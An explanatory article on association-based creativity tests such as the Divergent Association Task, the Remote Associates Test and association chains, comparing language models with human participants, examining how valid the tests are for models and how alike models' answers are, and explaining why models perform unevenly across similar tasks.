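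Mednick's own measure was the Remote Associates Test (RAT), in which people see three words and try to find a fourth that links them. For cottage, swiss and cake, the answer is cheese. In *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity*, participants had 15 seconds for each item, such as cream, skate and water (ice).

The RAT is easy to mark, but psychologists have criticised it for having only one right answer, as Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*. Someone who finds a clever link that the test's designer didn't think of gets no credit.

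Models may also have seen published test items in training, and may simply remember the answers. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) cites evidence that GPT-3 could reproduce text from psychology journals and test manuals.

Word-grouping puzzles such as the *New York Times* game Connections also have fixed answers. The player sorts 16 words into four groups of four, and some words seem to fit more than one group. In a grid with bass, perch, pike, heel, tongue and lace, "sole" could be a fish or part of a shoe, and the player has to work out which group needs it. In 2023, Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested language models on similar puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, and in their paper's title they described the models as "fixated by red herrings". Those models are long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to how current ones would do.

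### How the Divergent Association Task works

Olson and colleagues wanted an open-ended test that a computer could score. Their Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings and uses. Proper nouns and technical terms don't count. The instructions tell people not to look around the room for ideas, because in early trials people named objects on their desks, which tended to be related and lowered their scores. Most people finish in about a minute and a half.

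The scoring uses word embeddings. GloVe, a program available from Stanford NLP's *GloVe* page, gives each word a list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in billions of web pages. The list for "cat" is much more similar to the list for "dog" than to the list for "thimble", because people use "cat" and "dog" in similar contexts.

Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the distance between two words depends on the angle between their arrows:

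d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To get a · b, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so this measure is called cosine distance. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and more than 1 if they point away from each other.

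The DAT score is 100 times the average distance between the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs:

DAT = (100 / 21) × sum of d over all 21 pairs

The other three words are spares in case of spelling mistakes.

In one of Olson and colleagues' examples, the distance is 0.77 between bag and bee, 0.74 between bag and burger, and 0.76 between bee and burger. The score for these three nouns alone would be 100 × (0.77 + 0.74 + 0.76) / 3 = 75.7. The participant's other words were feast, office, shoes and tree, and the full score was 78, which is about average. Shoes and bag were the closest pair, at 0.50.

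A participant who listed seven parts of the body scored 50, while one who wrote hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95. Scores almost never exceed 100.

People who do well on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) also tend to do better on other creativity tests, though a high score may not mean the same thing for a model.

The human average varies between samples. Olson and colleagues' first group, 141 Australian undergraduates, averaged 78.38, with a standard deviation of 6.35. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) report an average of 76.95 for people recruited and paid online. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) report an average of 80.86 for 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions.

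A model that scored 79 would therefore score above the first two groups' averages but below the third's. Age and gender probably don't explain much of the difference, because demographic factors together explained only 1% of the variation in scores in Olson and colleagues' larger sample of 8,572 people. Motivation may matter more, since people who take a creativity test out of curiosity have more reason to try hard than those who take it for a small payment.

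### GPT-4 against 100,000 people

Researchers began giving language models the Divergent Association Task (DAT) soon after ChatGPT appeared, in studies such as *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023). *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists another early study, in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3 and GPT-4, beat a large human baseline by a small margin. Hubert and colleagues gave the DAT and two other creativity tests to GPT-4 and 151 people, with identical DAT instructions for both, and concluded that such models are now more creative than people on tests of this kind.

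The largest comparison is in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). It compared models with 100,000 English speakers, half men and half women, split equally across five age groups. These people had heard about the study from news articles, social media or friends, and took the test on its official website. Each model took the test 500 times, each time in a new conversation.

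GPT-4 scored significantly higher than the average person, and Google's GeminiPro was about level with people. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several more beat the human average. But the top half of human scorers had a higher average than any model, and the top quarter and top tenth were further ahead still.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half of people is at about the 79th percentile, so a model can score below that average and still beat three-quarters of people. GPT-4's best result, an average of 85.6 at its most random setting, was higher than 72% of the human scores. The other 28% are still "a big chunk of people", as Olson said in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*.

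The top half is also an odd comparison group, because the researchers chose its members by their scores on the test itself. They compared the best human attempts with all of a model's attempts. Keeping only the best half of GPT-4's lists would have raised its average too. A fairer comparison with the most creative people would use people selected in some other way, such as by profession.

### Association chains and professional actors

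Qiu and Hu's study did include a group chosen by profession. It used association chains, in which the test-taker starts from a given word and repeatedly writes the first word that the previous one brings to mind, up to 20 words. Unlike in the DAT, neighbouring words are supposed to be related. A chain scores high if it moves far away from its earlier words over many small steps.

The program first gives each new word a score, which is its average distance from all the words before it:

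Aₙ = [ d(wₙ, w₁) + d(wₙ, w₂) + … + d(wₙ, wₙ₋₁) ] / (n − 1)

The chain's score is the average of these values from the second word to the last.

Suppose someone writes bag, shoes, tree, bee. By Olson and colleagues' distances, shoes is 0.50 from bag, so A₂ = 0.50. Tree is 0.73 from bag and 0.80 from shoes, which average to A₃ = 0.765. Bee is 0.77 from bag, 0.86 from shoes and 0.59 from tree, which average to A₄ = 0.74. The chain scores (0.50 + 0.765 + 0.74) / 3 = 0.67. Ending with another word for luggage would have lowered the score, because each new word is compared with all the earlier ones.

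Qiu and Hu took their human data from a 2019 study by Kurt Gray and colleagues, which included a representative sample of American adults and a group of professional actors. The seed words were bear, table, candle, snow, paper and toaster. Four highly ranked models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek, each wrote six chains for every seed.

The models and the general sample showed no significant difference, while the actors scored significantly higher than every other group. The highest human score was 0.850 and the highest model score was 0.825. These are some of the chains that began with "candle", with scores for all 20 words:

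| Written by | First eight words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional actor | candle, flame, basketball, dad, lucky, irish, friend, wedding | 0.830 |
| Member of the general sample | candle, fire, water, swim, kids, family, love, marriage | 0.806 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | candle, blackout, darkness, night, sleep, dream, fantasy, story | 0.795 |
| Mistral Large | candle, wick, flame, heat, melt, liquid, water, rain | 0.711 |

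The step from "flame" to "basketball" presumably made sense to the actor. Another actor went from "toaster" to "bread", "money" and "struggle", and later gave a run of similar-sounding words, such as "flounce", "bounce" and "bunny". Links based on sound or private memories can quickly lead to words with distant meanings, and people used them more than models did.

The actors were a very strong comparison group. Qiu and Hu chose them partly because they had the highest scores in the original study, and improvisation exercises often involve a similar task. Accountants or surgeons might not have beaten the models.

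The models' tie with the general sample is less certain than their loss to the actors. Qiu and Hu used all the human data without removing careless attempts, and the lowest human score was 0.346, while no model scored below 0.689. A few people who barely tried could have lowered the human average to the models' level.

The four models compared with people may not have been the best available. Qiu and Hu picked them by their overall popularity with users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't among them, but it scored highest, at 0.789, ahead of all four, in a separate test of 34 models with different seed words.

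### Connecting a radio to the Milky Way

Models have a much clearer lead when the links have to be facts. Schapiro and colleagues asked 35 models and 75 people to connect pairs of unrelated things through a chain of true statements. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are much newer than those in the other comparisons. Claude Opus 5 connected a radio to the Milky Way in four steps. Radio aired the song "Vincent", the song is a tribute to Vincent van Gogh, van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and the painting's swirls depict the Milky Way.

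On average, the models' chains were entirely factual 59.0% of the time, compared with 22.1% for people. Schapiro and colleagues also tested analogies and blends of two ideas. For analogies, the models produced a valid answer 53.4% of the time and people 32.9%. For blends, the figures were 43.4% and 12.8%. Every model had a higher overall score across the three tasks than people did.

This is a large lead over the average person, but it probably reflects general knowledge as much as skill at association. A person might connect radios with the Milky Way through a childhood memory of listening to one on a camping trip, which is a good association but not a chain of public facts. Models have read about far more songs, paintings and scientists than any person could, so they have many more facts to choose from.

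The human baseline also has problems. Participants were recruited online and had to complete 15 items each, with skipped items scored as zero. The researchers excluded people they suspected of using AI, which reduced the sample from 120 to 75. A single language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether each statement was true. These choices may have lowered people's scores somewhat, but they seem unlikely to account for a 37-point gap.

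### Why the results disagree

Small changes to the instructions can raise or lower a model's DAT score. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose words with varied etymologies, both scored higher than with the standard instructions. Telling them to use opposites lowered their scores, because words like "light" and "darkness" appear in similar contexts. Every model also scored higher with the standard instructions than when asked simply for a list of ten words.

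People in these studies got only the standard instructions, so a model that outscores them when given the etymology hint has had help they didn't get. Nobody knows yet whether the hint would also help people, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues suggest testing this.

Another cause is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a low temperature, a model picks its most likely words almost every time. GPT-4's average score rose significantly as the researchers raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, so two studies of the same model can get different results just by using different settings.

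Models also repeat words across lists far more than people do. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60%, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of people's lists. Five hundred lists from GPT-4 are therefore more like 500 attempts by one person than one attempt each by 500 people. They give a precise estimate of GPT-4's average with that prompt and setting, but are little help in predicting its average with other prompts or settings.

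Newer or larger models don't reliably score higher. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, did significantly worse than GPT-4, and put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. Vicuna, a much smaller open model, beat some far larger ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *CreativityPrism*. The largest led by about 15% in creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking, which included the DAT, possibly because developers put much less effort into training models for this kind of task.

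Zhuo and colleagues looked at size more systematically, using 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. Each took the DAT 700 times. Their simplest formula for the average score is:

score = 72.85 + 1.52 × L + family adjustment

L is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size in billions of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size adds only about 1.5 points. A more complicated formula, in which the benefit of extra size shrinks as models grow, fitted the scores better.

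Differences between model families were much larger. The family adjustment is 0 for ChatGPT models, 6.05 for Kimi and −4.94 for Qwen. The only Kimi model in the study, Kimi 2.6, has a trillion parameters, so L is 3 and its score is 72.85 + 4.56 + 6.05 = 83.5, above the human average of 80.86. The same calculation gives an average of about 78.8 for the two Claude models and 76.8 for the five ChatGPT models, both below the human average.

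Whether models appear to beat the average person therefore depends on which ones are tested, since Kimi scored above that average and ChatGPT scored below it. These figures are weak evidence about the best model in each family, because the ChatGPT average includes the old GPT-3.5 and the sizes of the closed models are outside estimates. The newest models Zhuo and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also have successors now. Still, a model can be far more capable than GPT-4 in most respects without being better at naming unrelated nouns.

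Finally, studies compare models with different people, which matters especially here because human scores vary so much. Domanti and colleagues compared GPT-4o with 81 psychology students on the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. GPT-4o's ideas were more original than the less creative students' ideas but less original than the more creative students'. Its scores clustered around the human average, while the students' scores varied much more. Qiu and Hu found the same pattern in association chains, where people wrote both the best and the worst. A model like this can match the human average, beat nearly everyone who isn't trying, and lose to nearly everyone who is unusually good at the task.

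## What do association scores measure in a language model?

Psychologists use the Divergent Association Task (DAT) because people who name very different nouns also tend to do better on other creativity tests. When researchers began using it to compare the creativity of language models and people, nobody had shown that the same holds for models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 55 models. Those with high DAT scores tended to do better at creative writing, but they didn't give more varied answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. A very simple program also beat both models and people on the DAT.

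### A high score without any ideas

The program starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000. At each step, it calculates the average distance from each remaining noun to the ones already chosen, and adds the most distant noun. This procedure is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead.

Suppose the list contains only bag, bee, burger, shoes and tree, and the program starts with bag. Olson and colleagues' distances from bag are 0.77 for bee, 0.74 for burger, 0.73 for tree and 0.50 for shoes, so the program adds bee. It then averages each remaining word's distances from bag and bee, which gives 0.75 for burger, 0.68 for shoes and 0.66 for tree. It adds burger, and would continue the same way with a longer list.

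Over 120 runs with different starting words, the program averaged 94.1. The 55 models averaged 81.1 and people 78.4. The human figure is based only on the standard GloVe distances, while the other two are averaged over three sets of word embeddings, so the small gap between people and models means little. The program's lead over both is much larger.

The program does well because it works directly with the distances between words, which the test measures. People can't compare 42,000 nouns in their heads, so this method doesn't affect their scores. It might affect a language model's score, because the model has learned from a huge amount of text which words tend to appear together. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a model could get a high score by remembering a list of distant words, by carrying out something like the greedy procedure internally, or by using a general ability to connect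 distant ideas. Only the general ability should help it with other creative work.

They compare this with the digit span test, in which people repeat a string of numbers from memory. Digit span is useful in human intelligence tests, but giving it to a computer would be silly.

The program's success doesn't show that models use the same trick. A student with stolen answers would get full marks in a history exam, but the exam could still be a good test of the other students. The DAT's value as a test of models depends on whether the models that score well on it also do well at other creative tasks.

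### Random words and relevant words

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) had already compared the DAT scores of 15 models released between 2022 and 2025 with those of nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. Drawing random nouns is even simpler than the greedy program, yet none of the models scored higher at any temperature.

The random nouns may have had an unfair advantage. The DAT's instructions forbid technical terms, but the researchers' filter checked only that each word was a single common noun, and WordNet contains many obscure ones. GloVe tends to exaggerate the distances between rare words, so Nakajima and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, an embedding model that is less sensitive to word frequency. This reduces the exaggeration but may not remove it.

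Their other baseline used the same models but prompted them to choose words that "maximize" the DAT score. Most models scored higher with this prompt than with the normal instructions. Nakajima and colleagues count it as a baseline with no creative ability because it aims directly at the score. That seems too strong, since a person told to aim for a high score on a creativity test might just try harder. But the higher scores do show that a model's result depends partly on whether the prompt names the test.

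The paper that introduced the Conditional DAT argues that the DAT leaves out half of creativity, because a creative idea has to be appropriate as well as new. The Conditional DAT therefore adds a cue word, and each of the ten nouns must relate to it while still differing from the others. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship and inclusion.

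A model's words must first be closer to the cues than random nouns are. If they pass this test, the model's score is the average distance between its words, as in the ordinary Divergent Association Task (DAT). All 15 models passed. Smaller, faster models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally scored higher than larger, more advanced ones, whose words were closer to the cues.

Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe makes their answers more appropriate but less new. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring rule. Once a model passes the relevance check, it isn't penalised for drifting further from the cue, and doing so probably puts its words further apart. A model with a weaker grasp of the cue could therefore score higher. The human comparison is too small to settle the question, with only 99 lists from 11 people.

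### Which scores predict creative work?

Schapiro and colleagues judged each test by its validity and specificity. Validity is the correlation between models' scores on the test and their scores on a benchmark of creative work. Specificity is the correlation that remains after removing the part of the benchmark score that general capability predicts. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

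To see why specificity matters, imagine that models with a certain MMLU-Pro score usually get 1,400 points for creative writing, and one of them gets 1,450. The extra 50 points are the part that general capability doesn't explain. A specific test of creativity should give higher scores to models with a large surplus of this kind. The formula is:

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

Here v is the test's correlation with the writing benchmark, a is the test's correlation with general capability, and R is the writing benchmark's correlation with general capability.

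Suppose R is 0.8, and that a trivia quiz and a rhyming test both have a validity of 0.6. The quiz correlates 0.75 with general capability, so its specificity is (0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0. The rhyming test correlates 0.3 with general capability, so its specificity is (0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.6. Both tests predict writing equally well, but the quiz does so only because capable models are good at both trivia and writing.

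The table gives validity first and specificity second, and an asterisk marks statistically significant results. The association chains are scored the same way as Qiu and Hu's. In the Remote Associates Test (RAT), the test-taker has to find one word that links three others.

| Benchmark | DAT | Association chains | RAT | Conditional DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, users' votes (Arena) | 0.49\*, 0.39\* | 0.71\*, 0.41\* | 0.62\*, 0.15 | 0.00, 0.01 |
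| Creative writing, model as judge (EQ-Bench) | 0.76\*, 0.53\* | 0.71\*, 0.30 | 0.44\*, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.01 |
| Short stories, models as judges (Mazur) | 0.61\*, 0.68\* | 0.76\*, 0.52\* | 0.51\*, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.39 |
| Varied answers (Hivemind) | 0.30, −0.01 | −0.05, 0.07 | −0.24, −0.12 | 0.25, 0.31 |
| Varied and good answers (NoveltyBench) | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.17 | −0.02, −0.01 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Combining unrelated ideas (Kombine) | 0.69\*, 0.32 | 0.70\*, 0.22 | 0.58\*, 0.14 | −0.06, −0.26 |
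| Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.44\*, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.05, −0.04 |

The DAT was the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three creative writing benchmarks. It measures something other than general capability, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 88.5 on it, while the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7.

The RAT also predicted creative writing, but almost entirely because capable models do well at both. GPT-4.1 solved 29 of the RAT's 30 items, and Llama 3.2 1B solved none. Once the researchers controlled for general capability, the RAT no longer predicted anything significantly. The Conditional DAT, which Nakajima and colleagues designed as an improvement, predicted none of the seven benchmarks even before that adjustment, but its relevance measure alone correlated at 0.50 with users' votes on creative writing.

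Low specificity isn't always the test's fault. Arena's creative-writing ranking correlates 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, which leaves little for a creativity test to explain. Schapiro and colleagues proved that specificity can't exceed this limit:

v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

Even a test that predicted the Arena ranking perfectly (v = 1) could reach at most √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49, so the DAT's 0.39 on that benchmark is better than it looks.

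The evidence for the DAT also has weak points. Language models judged the writing in two of the three benchmarks, and may share some preferences with the models they judged. The main results average DAT scores from three sets of embeddings. With the standard GloVe distances alone, the DAT still correlated with all three writing benchmarks, but its specificity was significant only on Mazur's short stories.

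The last four benchmarks in the table also had small samples, of 20 to 28 models each. With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak correlation between DAT scores and varied answers.

### How well the tests work for people

Association tests are also only modestly valid for people. DAT scores correlate between 0.32 and 0.51 with scores on the Alternate Uses Task. Scores on that task correlate about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's self-reported creative achievements, according to two reviews that Schapiro and colleagues cite. Even at 0.22, the task accounts for less than 5% of the variation in reported achievement (0.22² = 0.048). *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a slightly higher average correlation, 0.27, between tests of this kind and a wider range of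 creativity measures.

The DAT's correlations with models' creative writing, between 0.49 and 0.76, are well above these averages for people, but this doesn't show that the DAT works better for models. A writing benchmark measures short pieces produced on request, while a person's achievements depend on years of effort, opportunity and luck. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, and it is easier to predict who writes well in a group that includes both beginners and novelists. Still, given the low human figures, it is unfair to dismiss the DAT for models simply because it is imperfect.

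### One original answer or many different ones

The DAT scores one list at a time, so a model can get a high average by giving nearly the same good list every time. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score of the 55 models and used the word "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists. One of them was quasar, moss, anvil, melody, verdict, bacterium, glacier, silk, hunger and algorithm. That list is excellent by the test's standards, but it would seem much less imaginative to someone who had read all 40.

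Schapiro and colleagues distinguish "point creativity", the ability to produce a single original answer, from "distributional creativity", the ability to keep producing different ones. They found no evidence that models with more point creativity have more distributional creativity, and call this uneven pattern "jagged creativity".

The difference matters because many people use the same model. A new bakery that asks for an unusual name may get a good one, but if 40 bakeries in the same city ask and 39 get the same name, that name is no longer unusual, even though the model's answer was just as good each time.

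Raising GPT-5.4's temperature to make its word choices more random didn't help. The model used "quasar" in 38 of 40 lists at a temperature of 1.5 and in all 40 at 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in every list at all three temperatures.

Some models combined high scores with variety. Cohere's Command R Plus ranked 14th of the 55 and used 351 different words out of a possible 400 in its 40 lists, while GPT-5.4 used 98. Part of Command R Plus's variety came from breaking the rule that every word must be a noun. One of its lists at a higher temperature included "shone", "grandiose" and "bubbly".

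The repetition seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Schapiro and colleagues compared five small models before and after this training. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the average number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The most extreme case was Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 341 different words to 13 while its score rose from 82.0 to 84.0. After the training, it gave nearly the same list each time, and that list happened to score above the human average.

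Asking a model for many answers and keeping the best is also a slow way to get an outstanding answer. In early 2025, Haase and colleagues gave 14 models the Alternate Uses Task. All 14 beat the average person, but only 0.28% of their answers (about one in 360) reached the level of the top 10% of human answers.

### Different models, similar answers

Different models often give similar answers, so a user whose model repeats itself may not get much more variety by switching to another. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared 102 people with models from seven developers. On the DAT, the models scored higher on average, at 80.1 against 75.3 for people. But the models' lists were more alike. The average distance between whole lists was 0.67 for two models and 0.82 for two people. The difference was larger on the Alternate Uses Task, at 0.46 for models and 0.74 for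 people.

The best-known study of this problem is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected models' answers to real users' open-ended requests. Two Alibaba models, asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

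In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the study exaggerated the effect. The study counted two answers as very similar if their embedding similarity was above 0.8, and its baseline was answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1. But two answers to the same request always have a good deal in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so a real but smaller effect remains.

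They also found that weaving metaphors made up only 3.3% of the original researchers' data, while 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river. This corrects the claim about two groups, but it makes the answers look even more alike. More importantly, nobody knows how often people would choose a river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small online survey, but abandoned it because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

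In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the argument about embeddings by counting identical words. He gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Even models that did not give the most common answer tended to agree on a substitute. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

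Oak is a sensible answer, because the models weren't asked for an unusual tree. Parikh compared the models' answers with published records of people's answers and found that, although people also have favourites, the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. Carrot made up 92% of the vegetables and potato less than 1%, even though "potato" is the more frequent word in English, so the models don't simply choose the most common word.

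It isn't clear whether different models' answers are becoming more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Each model answered each request once, and some of the change could be due to answers becoming more similar in length or layout rather than in ideas. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had become more conformist with successive releases, while the newest generation of Claude models had become less so.

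Prompts can make models' answers a little more varied. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be bold and original and promised them $200 for the best score, the average distance between models' answers on the Alternate Uses Task rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well short of the human 0.74. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to free models from obvious solutions and found that individual ideas became more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole stayed alike and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

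## Why can a model beat people at one language task and fail at a similar one?

Tasks are often hard for language models and for people for different reasons. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for models' uneven performance: some tasks closely resemble what models are trained to do, common answers are easier for models than rare ones, models can produce good work without being able to judge it, and developers can train some skills more easily than others. The effect of common answers has the best experimental support. How much each explanation accounts for current models' strengths and weaknesses is mostly conjecture.

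### An experiment with consultants

A model has a jagged profile if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that people find similar or easier. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) popularised the image of a jagged edge through an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as brainstorming ideas and writing a press release. The other half had to work out which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with guidance on using it.

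GPT-4 helped a lot with the shoe task. Graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10, those with GPT-4 5.7, and those who also had guidance 5.9. On the brand problem, 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and guidance. The recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 still scored higher for coherence.

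The researchers designed the brand problem so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, and checked in advance that it did. The experiment therefore shows that such problems exist in ordinary office work and that skilled people don't always spot them, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also tested people working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone. A current model might well solve the problem.

### Predicting text and writing it

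Language models became better than people at their first training task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), while they were still bad at most other things. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) turned this task into a game. Sixty players, paid $30 an hour, saw part of a web page and guessed the next token. They then saw the right token and guessed the one after it.

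Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap may have come from the format, since players had to guess fragments of words as well as whole words, and the gap was considerably smaller on whole words. It was also smaller in an earlier study that used a podcast transcript, where 50 people combined scored 28% and GPT-2 scored 36%.

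A single guess doesn't show how confident a predictor is, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor is choosing between. A predictor that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 people instead saw two tokens at a time and said how likely each was to be the real one. The probability h that a person gives the right token y follows from ratios like these:

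h(y) = 1 / Σ [ h(x) / h(y) ]

The sum covers every possible token x, including y itself. Suppose there were only three tokens, and someone thought "tea" was twice as likely as "milk" and four times as likely as "soup". Their probability for "tea" would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. In practice, the researchers used GPT-2 to pick a few likely alternatives and adjusted for the rest. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, though probably in part because they are bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

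GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text but much worse at writing anything coherent, though the two tasks seem similar. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to judge how likely each plausible one is, and may need obscure facts such as the name of a town's mayor. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better than people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning.

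### Translations and summaries in training text

Predicting web text also gives a model practice at more useful tasks. Suppose a hotel's web page describes its breakfast in English and then in German. A model that can translate will predict the German much better than one that can't, so training on such pages rewards translation even if nobody set out to teach it.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) measured how much of this practice Google's model PaLM had. In its training data, 1.4% of the passages of ordinary language were bilingual, and they included more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages. Ordinary translation systems trained on these pairs did about as well as those trained on the same amount of data from WMT. In experiments with smaller models, this bilingual text explained part of their ability to translate.

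Models probably learn to summarise in a similar way, because Reddit posts with a TL;DR and news articles with bullet-point highlights put a summary next to its source. Training should also help with word association, because predicting the next word requires learning which words tend to appear together, and scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) depend largely on that. Both explanations are inferred from what the web contains, and neither has the kind of direct evidence that exists for translation.

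### Common answers and rare ones

If models learn their skills from training text, they should do best on whatever is common in it, even in tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, codes that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" A person who can decode one shift can decode any other by moving the letters back a different number of places.

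GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences in which each letter was shifted 1 place along the alphabet and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are common on the web, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3. The most common shift is 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers, and GPT-4 decoded about half of the sentences that used it. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts.

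The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on other pairs of tasks that differ mainly in how common they are.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | from the first letters | 76% | from the second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculating | multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
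| Disguising English words | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | an invented version, with "-uv" | 13% |

Sorting numbers is a useful check, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a likely piece of text. When each letter had been shifted by 13 places, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a scrambled order. It often replaced a surprising word with an expected one, such as "otters" with "others" in a sentence about the need to collaborate.

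McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | code) ∝ P(code | answer) × P(answer)

Here P(code | answer) is how well the coded letters fit a possible answer, and P(answer) is how likely that answer is as text. Only one answer to a cipher fits, so how likely it is as text shouldn't matter. But a model that has only partly learned the code will also consider answers that don't quite fit.

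Suppose the letters seem to fit "otters" 20 times better than "others", but "others" is 1,000 times more likely in that sentence. The model then favours "others" by 50 to 1. If it learned the code so well that "otters" fitted 100,000 times better, it would favour "otters" by 100 to 1. GPT-4 was so poor at decoding a shift of 10 that one of its answers was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

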